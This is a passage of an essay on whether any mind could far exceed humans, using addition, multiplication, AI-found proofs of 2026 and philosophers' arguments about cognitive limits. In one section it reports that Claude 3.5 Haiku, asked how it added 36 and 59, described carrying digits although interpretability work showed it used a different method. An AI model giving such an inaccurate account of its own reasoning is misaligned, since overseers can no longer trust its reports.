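This result is also in dispute. Stanislas Dehaene, one of the researchers on the Mundurukú study, did not believe it, according to Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon*. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora tested the Pirahã again in 2012 and found that they could not reliably match more than three objects even when everything was in view. All three teams agree that the Pirahã have trouble with larger quantities that they have to remember. This matters most for arithmetic, because anyone doing a sum has to hold one number in mind while dealing with another.

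In *Language as a Cognitive Technology*, Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) tested whether something else about life in the Amazon, such as unfamiliarity with tests, could explain these results. They gave English speakers similar matching tasks while preventing them from counting, and the English speakers performed much like the Pirahã. These speakers had grown up with numbers and were used to tests, so losing the ability to count was enough to produce the pattern.

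Yarvin's comparison therefore mixes intelligence with schooling, because only his reader has been to school. An equally intelligent adult who never learned to count would have a much smaller lead over the cat, despite having the same brain design as the reader. So at least part of the gap between 14 and 140 on his scale, as far as addition goes, comes from having learned a method.

### How much of the lead comes from the brain?

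Many cats spend their lives around people who count, but they never learn to count. A child in the same house does, so their brains must differ in some relevant way.

The obvious candidate explanation is brain size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. She estimates that the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the brain where much of reasoning happens, has about 250 million neurons in a cat, 6 billion in a chimpanzee and 16 billion in a human. So we have about 64 times as many as a cat but fewer than three times as many as a chimpanzee.

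These counts are a poor match for ability in arithmetic. A chimpanzee has 24 times as many cortical neurons as a cat, so if neuron count determined this ability, chimpanzees should be much closer to us than to cats. In one experiment that Cantlon and Brannon describe, a chimpanzee who had learned numerals added up hidden oranges correctly, but only when the total was less than four. Alex did better with a much smaller brain, although parrots pack their neurons very densely. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons in total, so if Howard's results hold up, its ability to add even one would be remarkable.

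There may be a threshold somewhere between 6 billion and 16 billion cortical neurons above which a brain can learn to count without limit. This would be hard to test, since we know of only one species above that threshold. The wiring may also matter more than the number of neurons. Either way, we can't predict from neuron counts what a brain with 100 billion cortical neurons could do.

In 2007, the psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues looked for the difference more directly. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half, who could talk but had no schooling. Some tasks were about the physical world, including space, quantities, and cause and effect. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone else or following a person's gaze. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right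 and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got 74% right and the apes about half as many.

Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that humans have a special talent for learning from others, rather than being better at everything from the start. But the social tests may have been unfair to the apes, because humans, not apes, demonstrated the solutions and gave the signals. The children were also only two and a half, and their brains were far from fully developed, so a tie at that age doesn't show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees would tie if neither had any culture.

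A later study supports this second worry. In 2014, Victoria Wobber and colleagues compared children with chimpanzees and bonobos between the ages of two and four. The two-year-olds were again about level with the apes on physical tasks, but by four the children did better, while the apes had hardly improved. But a four-year-old has had two more years of both brain growth and teaching, so the result fits both explanations.

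### How much comes from other people?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich thinks culture is the main reason for our success. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), he argues that people are not especially good at solving new problems alone. European explorers starved in the Arctic, for example, where Inuit families lived well with techniques that had accumulated over many generations. Once useful knowledge began to build up, natural selection favoured people whose brains were better at absorbing it. In his account, the brain matters largely because it lets us copy other people.

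Henrich illustrates this with two imaginary populations, Geniuses and Butterflies. A Genius invents some useful thing once in ten lifetimes, and a Butterfly invents it once in a thousand. But a Genius has one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten. Someone whose friend has the invention learns it only half the time.

Let *p* be the share of Geniuses who have the invention in the long run. A Genius lacks it only after failing both to invent it (probability 0.9) and to learn it from their one friend (probability 1 − *p*/2), so 1 − *p* = 0.9(1 − *p*/2), which gives *p* = 18%. For Butterflies, who have ten friends, the equation is 1 − *p* = 0.999(1 − *p*/2)¹⁰, which gives *p* = 99.9%. Although Geniuses are a hundred times as inventive, most of them never get the invention. If they had ten friends too, their share would also rise to 99.9%, so among people with plenty of friends, being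 more inventive makes almost no difference to the final share.

It does affect how soon the invention appears. In a group of 100 Geniuses, someone will almost certainly invent it in the first generation, while 100 Butterflies would take about ten generations on average. The model also assumes that both groups can invent the same things, so it leaves out the advantage of a mind that could invent something no Butterfly ever would.

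The history of arithmetic fits Henrich's account fairly well. *Limits to Learning*, an online essay that draws heavily on his book, points out that the Romans used their clumsy numerals for centuries without replacing them. They were presumably as clever as the people who later learned Hindu-Arabic numerals. The essay also suggests that hardly anyone would invent counting to a hundred if they grew up among people who didn't count.

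The same essay also makes claims that go much further than this evidence supports. It says that the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees is "small to none", and that a cat's brain could probably match the language model GPT-4 if we could set the strengths of its connections directly. But chimpanzees who have spent years with human teachers still learn each number separately, and a four-year-old soon overtakes them. Even if the main human talent is absorbing what others know, that talent is still a difference between individual brains, and it has very large effects.

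If our lead over cats comes from having a better brain, an even better brain might have a comparable lead over us, as defenders of the steep scale expect. But some of our lead came from crossing a threshold, the ability to learn to count without limit. We have already crossed it, so a superintelligence would need to cross a different one to gain a similar lead that way.

If most of our advantage over cats comes from culture, a single mind much cleverer than ours might gain surprisingly little on its own, just as a Genius with one friend does. *Limits to Learning* draws this conclusion. It compares having an IQ of 200 with having immediate access to all the research papers of the next fifty years, and argues that knowledge soon becomes worth more than additional intelligence. By this reasoning, we can infer little from the gap between cats and people about what more intelligence would do for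 a person.

This should not reassure us much, because machines could be much better than we are at learning from one another. People pass on knowledge slowly and lose some of it along the way, but anyone who has the file of an AI model's learned connections can copy it exactly. In Henrich's model, if learners always pick up the invention from a friend who has it, everyone has it in the long run, even if Butterflies have only one friend each. Machines that shared everything they learned might therefore accumulate knowledge faster than any human society, without being individually cleverer than people. But copies with the same training know the same things, so how much they gain by sharing depends on how much each finds out for itself.

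## Could any mind understand addition much better than we do?

To add 478 and 356, a schoolchild writes one number under the other and starts from the right. Eight and six make 14, so the child writes 4 and carries 1. Seven, five and the carried 1 make 13, so the child writes 3 and carries 1. Four, three and 1 make 8, so the answer is 834. Anyone who knows the hundred sums of two single digits can do this. The carry never exceeds 1, because even 9 + 9 + 1 is 19.

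The rule always gives the right answer when followed correctly, however long the numbers are. It is also close to the fastest method possible for a mind that works on one column at a time. Changing any one digit of either number changes the total, so a correct method has to read every digit, and carrying reads each digit once. A mind that could work on many columns at once could still save time. Computer chips can work on all the columns at once and then settle the carries by combining neighbouring columns into pairs, fours, eights and so on. A 1,000-digit sum then takes about a dozen rounds instead of 1,000 steps, but the total work doesn't fall.

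Somebody who gets each column right 99% of the time will get only 37% of 100-digit sums right, while a calculator will get them all right. But the calculator uses much the same rule in binary, and few people would say that it understands addition better than they do. Yarvin is right about doing sums, because the ceiling is a perfect score and a person with a pencil and enough patience can get very close to it.

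### A skill that only looked finished

Multiplication once seemed as fully understood as addition. The school method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, so two n-digit numbers take about n² steps. In the 1950s Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, conjectured that no method could be essentially faster. He reasoned that people had multiplied this way for thousands of years and would have noticed a better way if one existed. Yarvin reasons similarly when he says that our technological culture has left few patterns to find.

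Kolmogorov presented the conjecture at a seminar in Moscow in 1960. Within a week, a 23-year-old student, Anatoly Karatsuba, had refuted it. To multiply 47 by 36, the school method uses four products of digits: 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6. Karatsuba found a way to do it with three multiplications. The first two are 4 × 3 = 12 and 7 × 6 = 42. The third multiplies the sums of each number's digits, 11 × 9 = 99. Subtracting 12 and 42 from 99 leaves 45, the sum of the two skipped products, 4 × 6 and 7 × 3. The answer is 12 hundreds, 45 tens and 42 ones, or 1,692.

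Saving one small product gains little, but the method works equally well when the "digits" are the two halves of a very long number, and you can apply it again to each of the smaller products. Doubling the length of the numbers then triples the work instead of quadrupling it, so the number of steps for n-digit numbers grows as n to the power 1.585. Other mathematicians improved on this, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n.

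| Two million-digit numbers | Growth in steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| School multiplication | n² | 17 minutes |
| Karatsuba (1960) | n^1.585 | 3 seconds |
| Harvey and van der Hoeven (2019) | n log₂ n | 0.02 seconds |
| Addition by carrying | n | 0.001 seconds |

The times are only a rough guide, because the formulas leave out constant factors. The omission is enormous for Harvey and van der Hoeven's method, which they say starts to apply only to numbers with far more digits than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computers that multiply very long numbers use older methods, which are much faster in practice even though their formulas are slightly worse.

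Multiplying matrices, which are square grids of numbers, has a different history. The school method for two n × n grids takes about n³ steps. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two grids with seven multiplications instead of eight, which lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. Researchers then spent decades lowering the exponent to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). They hoped to reach 2, since just writing down the answer takes n² steps.

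In October 2026 OpenAI posted a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, found by an internal model. On 24 November it posted a 111-page proof that no method can do better, which Maier (2026) discusses in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If we again ignore constant factors, multiplying two grids with 10,000 rows takes a trillion steps by the school method, 3 billion by the best human method and 1 billion by the best method possible. People had already cut the work about 330-fold, and only a threefold saving remained.

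Yarvin would predict a ceiling like this, close above what people had already achieved. But nobody knew it was there until the proof appeared. Kolmogorov had believed in a limit to multiplication that didn't exist, and the experts on matrices had hoped to get below one that turned out to be real. Experts seem to be poor judges of how much a skill can still improve, even when it is as well defined as multiplication.

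### Doing sums and understanding them

But Yarvin wrote about understanding addition, and someone can do sums without understanding them. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the internal steps by which one of the company's language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path through its network estimated the total at around 92. A separate path used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together these gave 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5, so the model reached the answer without carrying.

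When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. That is a correct way to add, but it wasn't how the model had reached its correct answer. The model had presumably learned the explanation from text that people wrote, and developed its actual method separately while learning to predict the next word. A high score on sums is therefore weak evidence of understanding, at least in a machine.

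For a person, understanding addition probably means knowing why carrying works. The 7 in 478 stands for seven tens, and the 1 carried from 8 + 6 = 14 stands for one more ten. A bright ten-year-old can grasp this fully, and there is no deeper explanation of the rule for a superintelligence to discover. If this is what Yarvin meant, he is right again.

Mathematicians know things about carrying that ten-year-olds don't. In 2009 Persi Diaconis and Jason Fulman showed that the carries in a long column of random numbers follow the same probabilities as a pattern found in repeatedly shuffled cards. Knowing this doesn't make them better at sums, but it would be odd to deny that they understand addition better than the rest of us.

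### Addition as a subject

In one respect people have understood addition completely since 1929. That year Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, published a procedure that can decide whether any statement about whole numbers is true, if the statement uses only addition, comparison and logical words such as "not", "every" and "there is". One such statement is that every number is even or odd, which can be written as "for every x there is a y such that x equals y + y or y + y + 1". The procedure removes the variables one at a time, for example by replacing "there is a y such that x = y + y" with "x is even", until only plain arithmetic is left to check. Logicians call a theory decidable if it has a procedure like this.

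No superintelligence could settle a statement of this kind that Presburger's procedure can't. It could settle some of them sooner, but Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that the hardest statements take a number of steps that grows as 2 to the power 2^(cn), where n is the length of the statement and c is a constant. A large supercomputer could run 2⁸⁰ steps in about two weeks. A computer a trillion times as fast could run about 2¹²⁰ steps in the same time, but the longest of these hard statements it could settle would be only about 9% longer.

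Presburger's statements can include x + x + x but not x times y. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that once a theory covers both addition and multiplication, no consistent set of axioms can prove every true statement, as long as a machine could check the proofs. Five years later Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide which statements are true. These results limit a superintelligence as much as they limit us, unless it can somehow do what no computer can. They also mean that any mind will always have more arithmetic to understand. Yarvin could answer that the remaining truths may be worth very little, and Gödel's theorem doesn't rule that out.

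Some of the hardest questions in mathematics are about sums. In 1742 Christian Goldbach suggested that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 20 is the sum of 3 and 17. A child can understand this conjecture, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved or disproved it. AI has proved a weaker version, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This version is weaker because it allows every prime, which has one prime factor, but also numbers such as 8 (2 × 2 × 2) and 12 (2 × 2 × 3).

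In 2024 Alexander Mangerel proved this for all sufficiently large even numbers, assuming the generalised Riemann hypothesis, another famous conjecture. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working with an internet user called Captain Sude, proved it for every even number greater than 2 without that assumption. Astra began with a two-page argument that covered the multiples of four. The Chinese outlet 新智元 overstated the result in its headline, *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), which calls it a major breakthrough on Goldbach's conjecture itself. Goldbach's conjecture is about primes, which are much rarer than odd-type numbers, so it is much harder to prove.

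AI programs have also contributed to additive combinatorics, the study of how sets of numbers behave under addition. The set {0, 1, 3} has six different sums (0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6) but seven different differences (0 and plus or minus 1, 2 and 3). Sets usually have more differences than sums, because 1 + 3 and 3 + 1 are the same while 1 − 3 and 3 − 1 are not. Mathematicians use an exponent to measure how far the differences can outnumber the sums, and they know it is at most 4/3. In May 2025 Google DeepMind's program AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound on this exponent from about 1.145 to 1.158. Later that month the mathematician Robert Gerbicz raised it to 1.173.

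In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved a conjecture that Jared Lichtman, an expert on the subject, had worked on for years. Paul Erdős and two colleagues had made the conjecture in 1966, about a certain sum taken over primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Since 1935, everyone who worked on such problems had begun by restating them in terms of probability. The model didn't, and found a short argument that they had all missed. Lichtman compared it to a new opening in chess. He, Terence Tao and several others then used the idea to prove further conjectures, so they had evidently understood it.

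### The proofs of 2026

The most famous of the problems solved was the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which is about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis that Mangerel had to assume.

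Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without a readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Two tools had also confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean.

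This last check matters because a computer can confirm a flawless proof of the wrong statement. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this with a fake version of Goldbach's conjecture. When Lean subtracts a larger whole number from a smaller one, the result is 0. Karazoupis used this kind of rounding to make 3 and 3 count as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The fake statement is true, so the six checkers that accepted its proof were right to do so.

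The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised almost everyone. In a comment reprinted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky pointed out that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035. He also argued that the result avoids a doubt raised by AI's previous successes, which is that the problems may have happened to suit machines. People had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as the test for decades, so nobody picked it after the fact. This is a fair point, but we can't infer from one success on a problem named in advance how many other problems AI could solve as easily. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is even older and has not been proved.

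Two other results from the autumn concern the limits of computation. Suppose a grid has 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, 9 at the bottom. There are six ways to choose three numbers from it with exactly one from each row and each column. The permanent is the sum of the products of these six sets, which *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)* (Gil, 2026) gives as 450. The determinant uses the same six products but subtracts three of them instead of adding them, which gives 0.

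A 20 × 20 grid has more than two billion billion such products. The determinant can be computed without working through them all, using shortcuts whose number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the grid's size, n. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut if you may only add and multiply. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of this conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Anthropic's proof shows that the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2 to the power c(log n)^(4/3), for some constant c, which eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives a slightly weaker bound for OpenAI's proof. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the number of steps needed could still be anywhere in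 the vast range between these bounds.

The theorem implies that no mind, however intelligent, can find an efficient way to compute permanents by adding and multiplying, because none exists. As Gil notes, a mind might do better with a method that works on the individual bits of the numbers. Whether such a method exists is closely connected to the open question of whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

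OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October. The conjecture has a consequence for the task of splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published an efficient method that always gets at least 87.8% as many links between the groups as the best possible split. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard, so an efficient method for doing so would make P equal to NP, and few experts believe the two are equal. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. The AI therefore went well beyond people at proving theorems, but its result implies that by 1995 people had probably already reached the limit of what an efficient method can guarantee on this task.

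### How much did people contribute?

We could credit some of this to the mathematicians who worked with the machines. Alpöge steered the search for the Riemann proof. He started from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a simpler analogue of the hypothesis, and guided Claude towards a setting where something similar might work for ordinary primes. But the later steps relied on a branch of number theory that he says he had not mastered, and he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." Claude had also tried and failed to prove the hypothesis that summer, though Anthropic reported that it had accidentally found a lesser result along the way.

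A similar argument concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI's model proved that they sometimes break down and give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this.

Steering can't account for everything, however. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. A person who types one request contributes very little to a proof. Expert guidance on the Riemann hypothesis had been available since 1859 without producing a proof, so whatever Claude added must have been essential.

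People might eventually have solved the problem without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, a researcher at Stanford who had used no AI. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* adds that a proof Masullo worked on several years earlier had not held up. Readers using AI models reported problems in the new draft within hours, and Masullo thinks it is far from ready. If somebody can repair it, the machine's lead would be a few years, still remarkable for a system that had failed at the same problem three months before.

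### Can people follow the proofs?

None of this is yet comparable to our lead over a cat. Nobody can teach a cat to carry digits when adding. If machines were that far above us, we couldn't follow their best work even when they showed it to us.

We can follow several of these proofs. Six days after they appeared, Daniel Lowengrub, who had thought about VP ≠ VNP as a graduate student, published *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof* (2026), in which he explains how the argument works and calls some of its ideas beautiful. The argument turns networks into formulas. Each network has a bottleneck, the smallest number of links you must cut to split it into two parts with at least a third of the points in each. If the bottleneck is β links and each link can take any of q colours, then computing the network's formula takes a number of steps that grows at least as fast as q to the power ½√β. A bottleneck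 of 100 links gives q⁵, and one of 400 gives q¹⁰. Since grids can have bottlenecks as large as you like, no fixed power of q is enough for all of them. The hard part is proving how the number of steps depends on the bottleneck, which takes new geometry that OpenAI also used in its proof about matrices.

Human experts have also gone through and understood the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, according to Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after. It limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks. A system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence found the proof in early November, on the third day of a run.

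The Riemann proof is a harder test. On the day it came out, Quanta Magazine reported that nobody yet understood its many steps. The number theorist Maksym Radziwill complained that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all." *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the length of a version in ordinary language at about 60,000 pages, which would take a mathematician more than three years to read at 50 pages a day. Alpöge had written that this version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he later said that was a joke.

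Much of that length was unnecessary. On 25 November somebody posted a version with 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original, and it passed the checks described in Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein had already drafted a 265-page guide with help from several AI models. It derives the hypothesis from a single inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. By 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians were crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. Even so, people seem to be gradually learning this difficult subject, whereas a cat makes no progress in learning to carry digits when adding.

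The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would go further and deny that the machine had proved anything. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof has to be something people can share, understand and learn from. Their definition rules out a superintelligence having a proof that is beyond us, but the machine would still have established something that we couldn't.

Their argument is stronger if the question is about understanding. Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, wrote that mathematicians had always used proofs as a stand-in for their real goal of furthering human understanding. He suggests giving people academic credit for explanations that make a result seem natural. Claude found a proof that no person had, but Alpöge could not get it to produce a version that people could read. Like Haiku with its sum, it was better at reaching the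 answer than at giving a useful explanation of how it got there. A mind that understood the Riemann hypothesis much better than we do should be able to do both.

We shouldn't take too much comfort from being able to follow these proofs, because the models learned mathematics from human writing and so tend to use concepts that people already have. The models also aren't superintelligences, since they don't far exceed people at nearly everything. They can show us what a mind somewhat above us in mathematics looks like, but Yarvin imagined a mind that scored a hundred times as much as his reader.

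It is also unclear what it would mean for a proof to be beyond us. Each rule that Lean applies is simple enough for a person to carry out by hand, so anyone could in principle check the Riemann proof. One of Rubinstein's checks covered 1,484,729 separate definitions and theorems. At one a minute, which is unrealistically fast, a person working eight hours a day would finish in about eight and a half years. They would then know that the hypothesis is true, but might not understand why, just as a child can learn to carry the 1 without understanding why it works.

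## Are human minds already close to the best possible?

Anyone could in principle check the Riemann proof, because each step is simple enough to carry out by hand. In 1936 Alan Turing argued that every computation can be broken into steps that simple, and David Deutsch concludes that nothing explicable is beyond human understanding. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine reasoning, doubts that any mind will be far above ours for a different reason, which is that he thinks human intelligence is already close to a theoretical optimum. Yarvin's argument requires a limit just above human intelligence, and either Deutsch's or Chollet's argument might provide one.

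### What Turing showed

Turing began by imagining a clerk who does sums on squared paper. The clerk looks at one square at a time, knows a limited number of symbols, and is in one of a limited number of states of mind. The symbol and the state together determine which symbol the clerk writes, whether the clerk moves one square left or right, and which state comes next. A finite table of rules therefore describes everything the clerk does, and a machine could follow the same table.

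A machine needs only a very short table to add 1 to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit. If the digit is 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If the digit is 0, or the square is blank, it writes 1 and stops. For example, it turns 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve) by changing the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1.

Turing then noticed that a table of rules is a string of symbols, so it can be written on the paper that a machine reads. He designed a machine whose own rules make it read another machine's table and follow it. Given the right table, this one machine can do whatever any other can, though it may take longer. A system is universal if it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory.

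A universal machine can be very simple. In 1996 Yurii Rogozhin described one with four states, six symbols and 22 rules. A person can learn 22 rules in an afternoon, so a person with a pencil and enough paper is universal too.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch makes his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch, who calls people "universal explainers", answers that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we lacked something that no amount of speed or memory could replace, part of the world could not be explained, and he thinks believing that is no better than believing in the supernatural.

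Working with pencil and paper can be impractically slow. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, with about 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. Producing one word, or piece of a word, takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each of those numbers. A person who did one operation every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would complete about a million a year. The first word would take them about 2,900 years, and a sentence of 20 words about 57,000.

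Deutsch would sensibly tell this person to use a laptop, which needs only seconds. But the laptop would be running the model, and it isn't clear that its owner would have understood anything. An early chess program illustrates the difference between carrying out a calculation and understanding it. Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote the program in the late 1940s, before any computer could run it. In 1952 Turing played it against a colleague, Alick Glennie, working out its moves on paper at about half an hour each, and the program lost. Someone who had never seen a chessboard could have done the same calculations and lost the same game without learning why any of the moves were bad.

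Deutsch's claim rests on people's ability to create explanations as well as follow rules. He holds that they do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, and that this process has no built-in limit. Turing's result doesn't establish that, because a universal machine can run any program it is given but may never find the right program by itself. A phone is as universal as Einstein in Turing's sense, but it can't explain anything until somebody writes software that lets it do so.

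Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers is a separate conjecture, and the evidence for it is mixed. Mathematicians do seem to be catching up with the AI proofs of 2026, but we would hardly notice an explanation that was permanently out of our reach. It is also unclear who counts as a universal explainer. Many people could not master quantum field theory in a lifetime of patient teaching. If they are still universal explainers, we can infer little from that about what a mind will ever understand in practice. If they aren't, people differ in how much they can explain, and some other mind might be able to explain more than any of us.

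Even if Deutsch is right, his argument helps Yarvin less than it seems to. A mind exactly like ours that ran a million times as fast would get through a 40-year career in 21 minutes. Deutsch's claim is about what people can understand eventually, but most practical problems have a deadline. A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative post on LessWrong, similarly argues that even if language allows a mind to represent anything, its intelligence would still depend on its speed and memory, which have no obvious point of completion.

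### Truths that may be closed to us

Some philosophers think our minds have limits that no amount of time would remove. The linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. Rats can learn many kinds of maze, but not one that requires turning right at every prime-numbered junction, because they have no concept of a prime. Chomsky argues that we should expect limits of our own, because the inborn structure that lets children learn a language quickly must also make other things hard or impossible to learn, much as the genes that give an embryo arms prevent it from growing wings. He thinks free will may be one of the mysteries.

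Colin McGinn made the best-known argument of this kind in a 1989 paper on consciousness. He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, but argues that we have no way to discover it. We find consciousness but no brain when we look inwards, and when we study the brain we find matter arranged in space, which we never need to mention consciousness to explain. McGinn concludes that we cannot reach the property that connects the two, although a different kind of mind might.

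Daniel Dennett objected that the comparison with animals fails. A monkey can't understand even the questions about electrons, let alone the answers, whereas we understand questions about free will and consciousness well enough to argue over them. Chomsky himself emphasises that an English speaker can in principle understand an unlimited number of grammatical sentences, so Dennett asked why we couldn't understand whichever set of sentences best explains consciousness.

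Dennett's reply weakens the analogy but doesn't prove that humans can understand every answer. Someone can understand each sentence of a long argument and still fail to grasp the argument. The right explanation might also need a concept that no combination of our words expresses. Neither side can settle the dispute with an example of a truth that humans can't understand, because anyone who could state that truth and show why it holds would already understand it.

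If McGinn is right, minds better than ours are possible, since one could understand what we can't. But that extra understanding might not be useful. A mind that had solved the problem of consciousness wouldn't necessarily be better than us at medicine or engineering.

### Chollet's ball

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or practice. For example, OpenAI's program Five practiced the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years, with only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, before it beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways to beat it reliably within days.

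He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, the score for one task is

skill × difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

where the difficulty reflects how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. The system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Suppose that two players reach the same level at a new game, and that each began with one unit of relevant knowledge. If one needed 4 units of experience and the other needed 99, the first divides by 5 and the second by 100, so the first is 20 times as intelligent on this measure. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to this efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one sign of it.

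A ceiling makes sense under this definition because a learner can't get more out of its experience than the experience contains. In posts from March 2026, Chollet called intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compared increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly spherical, further polishing makes little difference. He granted that clever people aren't quite at the optimum and that machines will have other advantages, including speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall. But he thinks people can already get most of those advantages from tools.

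### The best possible learner

In the early 1960s Ray Solomonoff precisely described an ideal way to predict the next symbol in a string of 0s and 1s. His method considers every program that a universal machine could run and gives a program of *L* bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It discards every program whose output conflicts with the string so far. The probability it gives each possible next symbol is proportional to the total weight of the remaining programs that output that symbol next.

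Suppose the string is 0101010101 and only two programs fit it. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 01 five times, then only 1s. The shorter program has 32 times the weight, so the method gives a probability of 32/33, or 97%, that the next symbol is 0.

This way of learning from experience is called Solomonoff induction. If a program of *K* bits can compute the true probability of each symbol, the squared errors in Solomonoff's predicted probabilities are guaranteed to add up to no more than about 0.35*K* on average, however long the string continues. For a 100-bit program, the total is at most about 35 over an infinite number of predictions, so the errors must eventually shrink to almost nothing.

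No machine can carry out the method, however. Counting the votes requires knowing which programs will run forever without printing the next symbol, and Turing proved that there is no general way to find out. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will stop. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own text and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about this program, so a checker that is always right can't exist.

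Nobody can measure how far people fall short of the ideal if nobody can compute it, which is a difficulty for Chollet. In simple cases, though, researchers can compare people's answers with the best possible ones. In 2006 Thomas Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum gave people one fact, such as how long a film had been running or how much money it had taken so far, and asked them to predict the total. The typical answers were close to the statistical optimum for most topics, as Chollet would expect. But the answers were averaged over many people, and individuals could be much further off. The topics were also everyday ones, which people have had a lifetime to learn about.

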